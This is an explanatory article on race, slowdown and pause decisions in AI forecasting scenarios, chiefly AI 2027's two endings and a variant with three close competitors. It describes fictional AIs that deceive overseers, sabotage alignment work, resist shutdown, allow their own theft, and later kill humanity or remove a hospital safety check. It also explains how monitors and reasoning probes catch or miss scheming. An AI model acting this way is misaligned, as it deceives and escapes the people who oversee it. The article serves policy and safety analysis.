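# Slowdown, pause and race decisions as branch points in AI scenarios

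## What a branch point is and how the pace of AI is measured

An AI scenario is a chronological story of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, usually with dates, actors and numbers. Think tanks, governments and independent researchers use scenarios to think through events that have no close precedent. Some of the best known split at a decision, where a company, committee or government chooses to race ahead, slow down or pause. That choice sets how fast AI improves from then on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) has two endings that divide at such a decision. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments deliberately delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

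### Scenarios, forecasts and branch points

A forecast gives a probability or a range of dates for an event, such as a 50% chance of reaching some milestone before 2029. Anyone can check it afterwards, but it doesn't explain how the event would come about. A scenario describes one path step by step, so readers can see who reacts to what. A path this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written, even when each step looks reasonable, because the uncertainty compounds with each step.

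Scenario authors differ in how much they intend to predict. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, calls the stories in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* "not predictive" and offers them to policymakers as plausible trajectories with the important decisions marked. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas), but their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project calls the story in *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one its authors think plausible enough to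 aim for. The dates in these works are therefore not necessarily the ones their authors expect.

A scenario set is two or more such stories built for comparison. CFG's team built theirs from nine yes-or-no factors. One is whether AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The factors allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a single timeline, so it is not a set.

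A branch point is the moment when scenarios that share a past diverge. A set of scenarios built by combining factors need not have one, since they can differ in several respects from the start. In *AI 2027*, the branch point comes when OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, discovers that its newest AI has lied to its researchers and must decide whether to continue at full speed or return to a less capable model. Both endings share everything before that moment, but the choice doesn't account for every later difference. The authors finished the race ending first, then wrote the other because they wanted a more hopeful one, starting from "roughly the same premises". The hopeful ending also depends on an assumption about how well research on alignment (getting an AI to hold the goals its developers intend) goes after the slowdown.

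### Race, slowdown and pause

Pace here means how much the most capable AI systems improve per unit of calendar time. A race is a decision to develop AI as fast as resources allow, accepting greater safety risks. A slowdown is a decision to keep improving AI, but more slowly or after returning to a weaker system. A pause is a decision to stop raising capability for a time, with or without a set end date.

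A pause can end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. The same month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) urged the industry in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to pause or to "substantially 'pace'" its most advanced work. Pacing in their sense is a slowdown under the definitions used here.

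Under these definitions, a company that trains a stronger model and keeps it from the public may still be racing. In January 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and survive there. Withholding the model looks cautious, but OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on using Agent-2 for its own research, where it triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. OpenBrain is still racing because its research has not slowed. Withholding a model does affect who can misuse it and what outsiders know. It also makes public products a poor guide to how fast a company is moving.

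The other hard case is a company that returns to a weaker model and continues improving it. This is a slowdown, because the company keeps raising capability from a lower starting point, even though its best system in use is worse than the previous one for some weeks or months. It would be a pause only if the company also froze the weaker model. This takes "the most capable systems" to mean those that developers still run and build on, which excludes a stronger model locked away on a server. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain returns to a weaker model, improves it and still ends up building a superintelligence.

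### What drives pace

AI systems improve through more compute and better algorithms. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI, and algorithms are the methods that turn a given amount of compute into performance. Kokotajlo and colleagues credited each with about half of AI progress at the time they wrote. AI systems that do AI research themselves are a third driver, and they contribute mostly by improving algorithms.

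*AI 2027* measures this third driver with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI doing research than with humans alone. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time, including experiments, thinking and coding, so a company whose engineers write code ten times faster may have a multiplier far below ten.

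The multiplier is a relative speed. Suppose that, with human researchers, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days at first. If humans would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AIs would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

Because the multiplier covers algorithms alone, it overstates the change in pace. If each half of progress counts equally and compute grows at its usual rate, the arithmetic is:

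overall speed-up = ½ × multiplier + ½ × 1

A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, rounded to "about 5x". By the same formula, doubling overall progress through algorithms alone takes a multiplier of 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure, about 2.5 to 3, and then estimates how much faster researchers must work to reach it. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates that labour must increase roughly 4 to 9 times.

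The labour needed to sustain double speed then grows, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that a company that has already sustained double speed for several months needs about 10 times the labour, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report for themselves. That agreement is suggestive, but self-reports of productivity tend to be too high, and the equal weighting of labour and compute is a convenient assumption that nobody has measured well. The scenario in *AI 2027* has the same bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster.

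### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* marks progress by what the AI can do and gives a date and a multiplier for each step.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
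| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The AI 2027 summary chart has one more step, a superhuman remote worker with a multiplier of 100, between the two kinds of AI researcher. AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long humans alone would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time by the speed-up expected from AI, so the gaps shrink from five months to three to one. The dates for the coder and the superhuman researcher fall before the branch point and apply to both endings, while the last two apply only if OpenBrain races. AI 2027 also says the whole progression could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

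Their later forecasts use slightly different names. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Measuring pace in the real world

No one can observe a progress multiplier directly, so analysts track what the models can do. One widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same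 number of points, so a steady rise on the index represents rapid growth in compute.

The best score on this public measure has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Among models without that ability, it had risen by 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the record was about 162, set in June by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and almost exactly on the trend line. Extending that line to mid-November 2026 gives about 168.

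METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks the evaluation group spent at the company, gives evidence of a more recent acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Still, METR's access to internal data let it see unreleased models that a public index misses.

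METR also measures time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete. *AI 2027* reports that it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The AI Futures Project now gives this measure less weight because no one knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. It prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

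A scenario that makes dated numerical predictions can be used to measure the pace of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace on its quantitative predictions. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier ones average over many indicators and the November one covers only the speed-up that comes from AI.

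Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a conditional forecast, meaning it holds only if a stated condition is met. The AI Futures Project openly adopted this condition in August 2026, after admitting that its authors had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Such forecasts treat pace as an outside driver, because they take the rate of improvement as given and derive what follows from it. A scenario can instead treat pace as a policy outcome, set by choices made inside the story. In *AI 2040*, for example, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

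## AI 2027: the committee vote and its two endings

Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had been an OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the group's material into a readable story.

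The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the October 2027 decision and asked which path from there would most likely leave humans in control. After several drafts, this became the slowdown ending. The race ending is therefore their best guess at what would happen, while the slowdown ending is their best guess at how things could go well. Readers who treat the endings as equally likely results of one vote misread the scenario, and much of the criticism concerns this point.

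### OpenBrain in September 2027

OpenBrain spends 2027 handing its research over to its own models. In March it lets them reason in streams of numbers, which AI 2027 calls neuralese, instead of in written English. The models become more capable, but researchers can no longer follow their reasoning by reading it. The multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10 by June and 25 by August. In September the company has Agent-4, a model whose individual copies do AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, but limited compute for experiments keeps the multiplier to about 50, or a year of algorithmic progress every week.

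OpenBrain's closest rival is DeepCent, which leads a state-run effort that pools China's AI teams. In February, Chinese spies stole Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model. The theft has kept DeepCent close even though DeepCent has only about 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with an AI R&D progress multiplier of 10. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats are unsuccessful.

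The White House has already made plans in case the American lead over China shrinks. One would use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to give the trailing American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue and agrees on little beyond an emergency shutdown system.

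### The evidence, the leak and the committee

Agent-4 doesn't share its developers' goals, because its training rewarded success at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. It hides this from its overseers while working towards a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals. The narrator tells readers this, but the people at OpenBrain have only clues.

OpenBrain uses the older Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement hints that Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also show Agent-4 dwelling on deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In earlier experiments on deliberately misaligned models, researchers found that the company's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming.

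Each clue could have an innocent explanation. Probes and red-teaming (attacking a model to expose bad behaviour) both raise false alarms. The experiments show what a scheming model could get away with, but not that Agent-4 is scheming. Sceptics inside the company add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it.

The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a system that humans can understand, even if that system is weaker. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and they fear that China would take the lead if they stopped alone.

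In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the company no longer makes the decision alone. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House is also worried about job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

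The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against them. They see a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and better monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

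The two camps disagree less about the facts than it seems. Neither has proof, so they are arguing over who has to provide it. Since the spring, OpenBrain has generally expected anyone who doubts its alignment techniques to justify the doubt. Better evidence would take time to gather, and the company's two-month lead limits how long it can take without falling behind.

In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The difference is two members' votes, and AI 2027 does not name those members. It attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the race ending has the same public anger and the same memo about misalignment. Nothing in the shared story makes one result more likely than the other, so each result is in effect the authors' choice.

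### The race ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain responds to the memo roughly as its chief executive proposed. It edits the document that sets out how the model should behave and retrains the model a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but the model remains misaligned.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, and OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of it in November 2027. DeepCent is three months behind by then. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December.

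The race ending also contains a second decision about pace. In November the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, because China's own safety researchers have made a frightening case that the AIs are misaligned and because a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down the Chinese government. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while the country is winning, and the President agrees. AI 2027 places the last chance to stop after the committee's vote, in December, which was probably the last month in which humans could still have controlled their future.

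After that, people no longer control how fast events move. By mid-2028 Agent-5 runs at about 200 times human speed, so it gains a century of experience in six months. By the end of the year, new factory zones in America and China are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

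### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling its expertise, since only about ten people inside the project had real experience in the field. The enlarged team takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. These contradictions convince the company's leaders, who shut Agent-4 down and restart older models. The slowdown has produced the proof that the committee lacked when it voted and that nobody ever obtains in the race ending.

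OpenBrain builds Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, on Agent-2's early training and leaves out neuralese, so Safer-1 reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is much less capable as a result, speeding up research barely 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. It still has the wrong goals because most of its training resembles Agent-4's, but researchers can spot any substantial plotting in its written reasoning.

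A multiplier of 20 is slow compared with 70, but it is twice OpenBrain's speed in June 2027 and a little below its speed in August. The vote therefore returns the company to the speed it had two or three months earlier.

OpenBrain loses its lead in the slowdown ending. It spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's. OpenBrain recovers by gaining compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Clever human ideas could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the research on both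 sides, so AI 2027 predicts that the side with more compute will pull ahead. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which performs about as well as the October version of Agent-4 and is also aligned. Researchers developed it by training many models, reading each one's reasoning to see how its goals had gone wrong, and changing the training method. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. AI 2027 calls these multipliers highly uncertain. For multipliers above about 25, it assumes an AI that is much better than the best humans at choosing which experiments to run.

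DeepCent faces a similar choice to OpenBrain's. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership orders it to use an alignment method that is supposed to be quick and reduce performance only slightly, but the method fails. OpenBrain could stop because it had a lead and could take its rivals' compute, and DeepCent has neither advantage.

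In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down only once, for about three months, with a race before and after. In December diplomats discuss a pause, a single international project and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The governments choose none of them, because neither side wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technology for checking on the other. In February Safer-3 gives the President the options of holding back and letting China overtake, racing hard, or making a deal, and the President chooses to race. When the first superintelligence arrives in April, some people ask for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

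### What the four months buy

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 | OpenBrain swaps Agent-4 (multiplier 70) for Safer-1 (20) |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 (250) | OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20% to 50% |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence (2,000) | DeepCent draws level |
| January 2028 | | Safer-2 matches the October Agent-4 |
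| February 2028 | | Safer-3 (200), against DeepCent's 150 |
| April 2028 | | Superintelligence |
| 2030 | AI kills almost all humans | World government under American control |

Superintelligence comes four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. After slowing down, OpenBrain needs until January to regain the capability it had in October, and it reaches a multiplier of 200 about three months later than in the race ending. The public would hardly notice the difference, because OpenBrain releases a superhuman model in May 2028 if it slows down and by mid-2028 if it races.

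The two endings also resemble each other after superintelligence. In both, America reaches it first, robot factories multiply, and the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1 to enforce a deal between them. AIs in government manage the loss of jobs so skilfully that people don't mind it, which AI 2027 describes in almost the same words both times. The main difference is whose goals the American AI serves. In the race ending, two misaligned AIs make the deal against humanity's interests. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 reports the negotiations truthfully to the White House, and China's misaligned AI betrays its own side. People then get cures for many diseases and a basic income, and they start to settle the solar system.

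Even in the hopeful slowdown ending, a committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful AIs, and voters know about it only in outline. In 2030, a bloodless coup that American and Chinese AIs have planned for years ends Communist Party rule in China, and countries join a world government under American control. Slowing down solves the alignment problem in this scenario but leaves the question of who controls the AIs largely unresolved.

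The slowdown ending of AI 2027 turns out well because OpenBrain uses the four-month delay to find a training method that aligns its AI. It does so in about two months, between Safer-1 and Safer-2. Had the problem needed two years, the same vote would have led either to a Chinese lead or to a misaligned American superintelligence that arrived slightly late. AI 2027 makes an optimistic assumption about the difficulty of alignment in the ending that depends on it. The endings would have been different if it had made that assumption about a company that kept racing, or not made it about one that slowed down. Comparing the two endings supports a narrower claim, that a short delay can be very valuable if alignment is nearly within reach and someone spends the time on it.

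### Objections to the slowdown ending

The fullest early criticism came from Max Harms, in a series of signed pieces published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms (2025) praised the scenario and considered its race ending the only realistic path. Harms wrote that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", but accepted that it wasn't meant to be realistic.

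Harms argues that a system as capable as Agent-4 would have foreseen that the committee might shut it down, and prepared for that. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has no reason to do anything dramatic, because OpenBrain will let it design its own successor as long as it seems trustworthy. A reply under Harms's post adds that people would crack down much harder on an AI that tried to break out than on one they had merely caught lying, and that an AI without OpenBrain's data centres would fall behind its competitors. These are good reasons for Agent-4 to wait in September, but they are much weaker after the leak, when the committee is openly considering a shutdown and waiting no longer gets Agent-4 what it wants. The slowdown ending needs Agent-4 to stay passive during those weeks.

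Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, arguing that people used to leading people will conclude that the AI needs better oversight, when it may need rebuilding from the ground up. Harms doesn't hold this view firmly, since engineers such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman might persuade the two leaders otherwise. The objection also applies less to the slowdown ending than it seems to. The Chinese leadership in that ending chooses a low-effort fix, as Harms would expect, but the American committee slows down partly because of the public, and only six of its members need to be frightened for it to do so.

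Harms expects any country that rolls back its models to lose its lead to its rival immediately. If both countries paused, enthusiasts for faster AI would take models abroad and start again there, and both governments would cheat in secret. Harms concludes that only a global moratorium could work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. In the scenario, DeepCent does catch up within two months and the two governments fail to agree on a mutual slowdown, but OpenBrain recovers because it has five times as much compute and chief executives hand over their companies without a lawsuit. Harms questions that recovery, because China might by then be level or ahead thanks to better algorithms, which would leave OpenBrain a larger gap to close with its extra compute.

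A more technical objection concerns how OpenBrain gets an aligned model. Harms approves of keeping the AI's reasoning in English and of not training that reasoning to look good. But if researchers train many models and keep those whose thoughts look safe, this favours models whose thoughts only look safe. Harms calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the field's name for training an AI against the signal that people use to catch it misbehaving. AI 2027 partly answers this, since its researchers use what they read to improve the training method instead of just discarding bad models. They still have to use the same readable thoughts to decide when the method has worked. If Safer-2 only looked aligned, the slowdown ending would become the race ending with a four-month delay.

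Harms also objected to the scenario's single front-runner. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together in 2025, and Harms thought it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more. Researchers change employers and talk at parties, and companies publish results, which helps those behind catch up. One of the scenario's authors partly agreed in the comments, writing that the race had come to look closer over the previous six months, but still thought one company could plausibly lead by a couple of months a few years later.

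Other readers complained that the story runs too smoothly, with no war, scandal or new law to interrupt it. Harms made a version of this point, and a commenter explained why a smooth path can still be the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of eight obstacles comes up, and each is equally likely. The path with no obstacle then has a 20% chance, twice that of any other path, even though something will probably go wrong. Similarly, the four-month delay in the slowdown ending assumes that the company hits no other trouble, and trouble would also affect DeepCent.

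*AI 2027* replies to these criticisms mainly in a note headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The note endorses the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but not many of the other choices in either ending. The authors expected their recommendations to be quite different, and in *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project recommended a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The note answers readers who took the slowdown ending for a plan, but not Harms, who objects that the story is improbable. The authors concede much of that objection by saying that they picked the story for its outcome.

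Harms and the AI 2027 team want much the same thing in practice. Harms thinks alignment researchers can now do useful work on existing models, so a long pause would no longer leave them stuck, and favours slowing AI down however unlikely that looks. When a commenter put the chance of a coordinated pause of more than three decades at about 3%, Harms declined to give a figure, replying that people shouldn't put probabilities on things they can largely decide for themselves, such as getting divorced. Readers who accept this will debate how the committee should vote instead of trying to forecast the 6–4 result.

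### Three companies a month apart

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes two of Harms's objections, the close race and the AI that resists, as its starting assumptions. The scenario came out of MATS, a research training programme, in cooperation with the AI Futures Project. In it, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario keeps the original dates so that readers can see the effect of these two changes. It also changes a few smaller assumptions: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AIs are more persuasive.

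The narrow gaps between companies discourage them from slowing down long before any committee meets, because each believes it would lose to its domestic competitors. Elaris at first keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. This puts it behind until new techniques let it switch to neuralese safely. In the summer of 2027, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9%. OpenBrain shows no sign of slowing and extends its lead.

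The crisis over Agent-4 comes in the same weeks as before, with a leaked memo on 10 October. NeuroMorph and Elaris respond by merging. This time there is no committee vote, and the President orders OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment under government supervision. Human experts can't settle the results, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The government also begins to consider a joint pause with China and to fund the technology to verify one.

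The order comes too late to contain Agent-4. It has prepared for the order and has already reached DeepCent through a theft it allowed to succeed. DeepCent learns a lot from the stolen copy, and by early November the US is behind China for the first time. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, as in the original, but moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The merged company puts 20% of its compute into alignment and control.

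In this variant, closer competition makes slowing down harder for each company, because a one-month lead leaves much less time for it than a two-month lead. But it also makes it easier for the government to stop the most dangerous AI, because Elara-3 can test Agent-4 and then replace it. In *AI 2027* the committee had no such substitute and had to use much older models. The variant doesn't show how much each change matters, because it also alters the smaller assumptions, but it undermines the idea that a country can slow its leading company without knowing where copies of that company's model are.

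The variant also ends in a treaty. According to a reader's comment under it, a new Consensus-1 limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50%, leaving the remaining 25% for humans to divide among themselves. Humans survive in that ending, but in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending an aligned American AI controls most of those resources.

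## How a decision becomes a rate of progress

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee affects the speed of research indirectly, by deciding whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. If it says no, a weaker model does the research and the multiplier falls from 70 to 20. A real board or government would also have to act through something concrete, such as a compute budget, a rule about publishing or the choice of model. Some of these change the level of capability, meaning how good the best systems are now. Others change only the rate at which that level rises, and their effects appear months later.

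### What each lever moves

Training with more compute produces a more capable model, so the rate of progress depends on how quickly compute grows from one training run to the next. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A limit on the size of training runs removes one source of further improvement but doesn't make existing models worse. Growth in compute may also slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait between starting a project and selling the result, so investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will expand in steps.

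Compute for experiments affects only the rate of progress. Researchers use it to test new methods, mostly on smaller models, and the methods that work go into a later full-size run. Cutting this compute doesn't change the models a company already has, and it may have little effect on the next one if its design is already settled.

AI systems that do research also affect the rate of progress, and they need surprisingly little compute. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments, and makes a year of algorithmic progress every month. Withdrawing its AI researchers is the fastest way for a company to slow progress, because it can do so in an afternoon, but it can bring them back just as fast.

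Publishing a method helps rivals catch up without helping the company that already has it, and publication can't be undone. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 methods listed for its own model, and even that probably overstates its share, since developers tend to cite themselves. Secrecy therefore protects a lead that a company could later use to proceed more cautiously, but secrets are hard to keep. In the scenario, many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, while stealing a model means moving a file of several terabytes.

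When a company returns to an older model, its best system in use is immediately less capable, and its research slows because the older model is worse at it. The company can reverse the decision as long as it keeps the stronger model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Adding the levers up

The scenario's half-and-half accounting turns these choices into one speed once the compute half can change as well:

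overall speed = ½ × speed of algorithms + ½ × speed of compute growth

Here 1 is the normal speed of each. With a multiplier of 10, freezing compute lowers the total from 5.5 to 5. Removing the AI researchers instead lowers it to 1, and doing both lowers it to 0.5. By this arithmetic, limiting compute slows progress a lot before AI does much of the research, but only a little afterwards. The committee's vote lowers OpenBrain's total from 35.5 to 10.5, so even the slowdown is more than ten times the normal pace.

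The equal split is only a rough estimate. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 2.0 doublings, the figure used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Estimates for algorithms vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, and in all of them the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), puts the gain at about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. That would make algorithms 44% of progress, close to the scenario's half. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 5.9 doublings, which would make them 74%. A 10-fold multiplier on algorithmic progress would speed up total progress 4.9 times in the first case and 7.7 times in the second. But the MIRI figure measures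 how little compute developers need to match a capability that already exists, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

The same method shows what limiting the AI researchers themselves would do. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long humans alone would take to get from one of the scenario's milestones to the next with no increase in training compute. Its medians are 19 years from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one and another 95 years to superintelligence. In the race ending, those 114 years of work take four months. If a regulator held the multiplier at 25, its August 2027 value, the same work would take about four and a half years (114 ÷ 25). The ranges around these medians are very wide, and at the low end of both, the work would take little more than two months under the same cap. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median date for superintelligence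 is April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

### How far research depends on compute

The accounting treats algorithms and compute as separate, but if researchers need a lot of compute for their experiments, freezing it slows both halves.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers partly account for the dependence of research on compute. They suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up the coding part of research about 100 times, but estimate that research as a whole speeds up only 5 times. They assume that most of a company's compute goes into one large training run and that teams share the rest, each doing perhaps one small run a week. Even when code takes almost no time to write, the teams still have to wait for runs to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Some people expect compute limits to stop the process altogether. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex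 Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers' labour can replace compute. They collected data on wages, compute prices, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, research stalls without more compute, however many researchers there are.

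Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor at 2.58, using a model in which research uses raw compute. In a second model, in which research uses experiments close in size to the largest models, their estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as frontier models grew. Neither result is strong, because there were only 27 observations and companies rarely disclose research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute.

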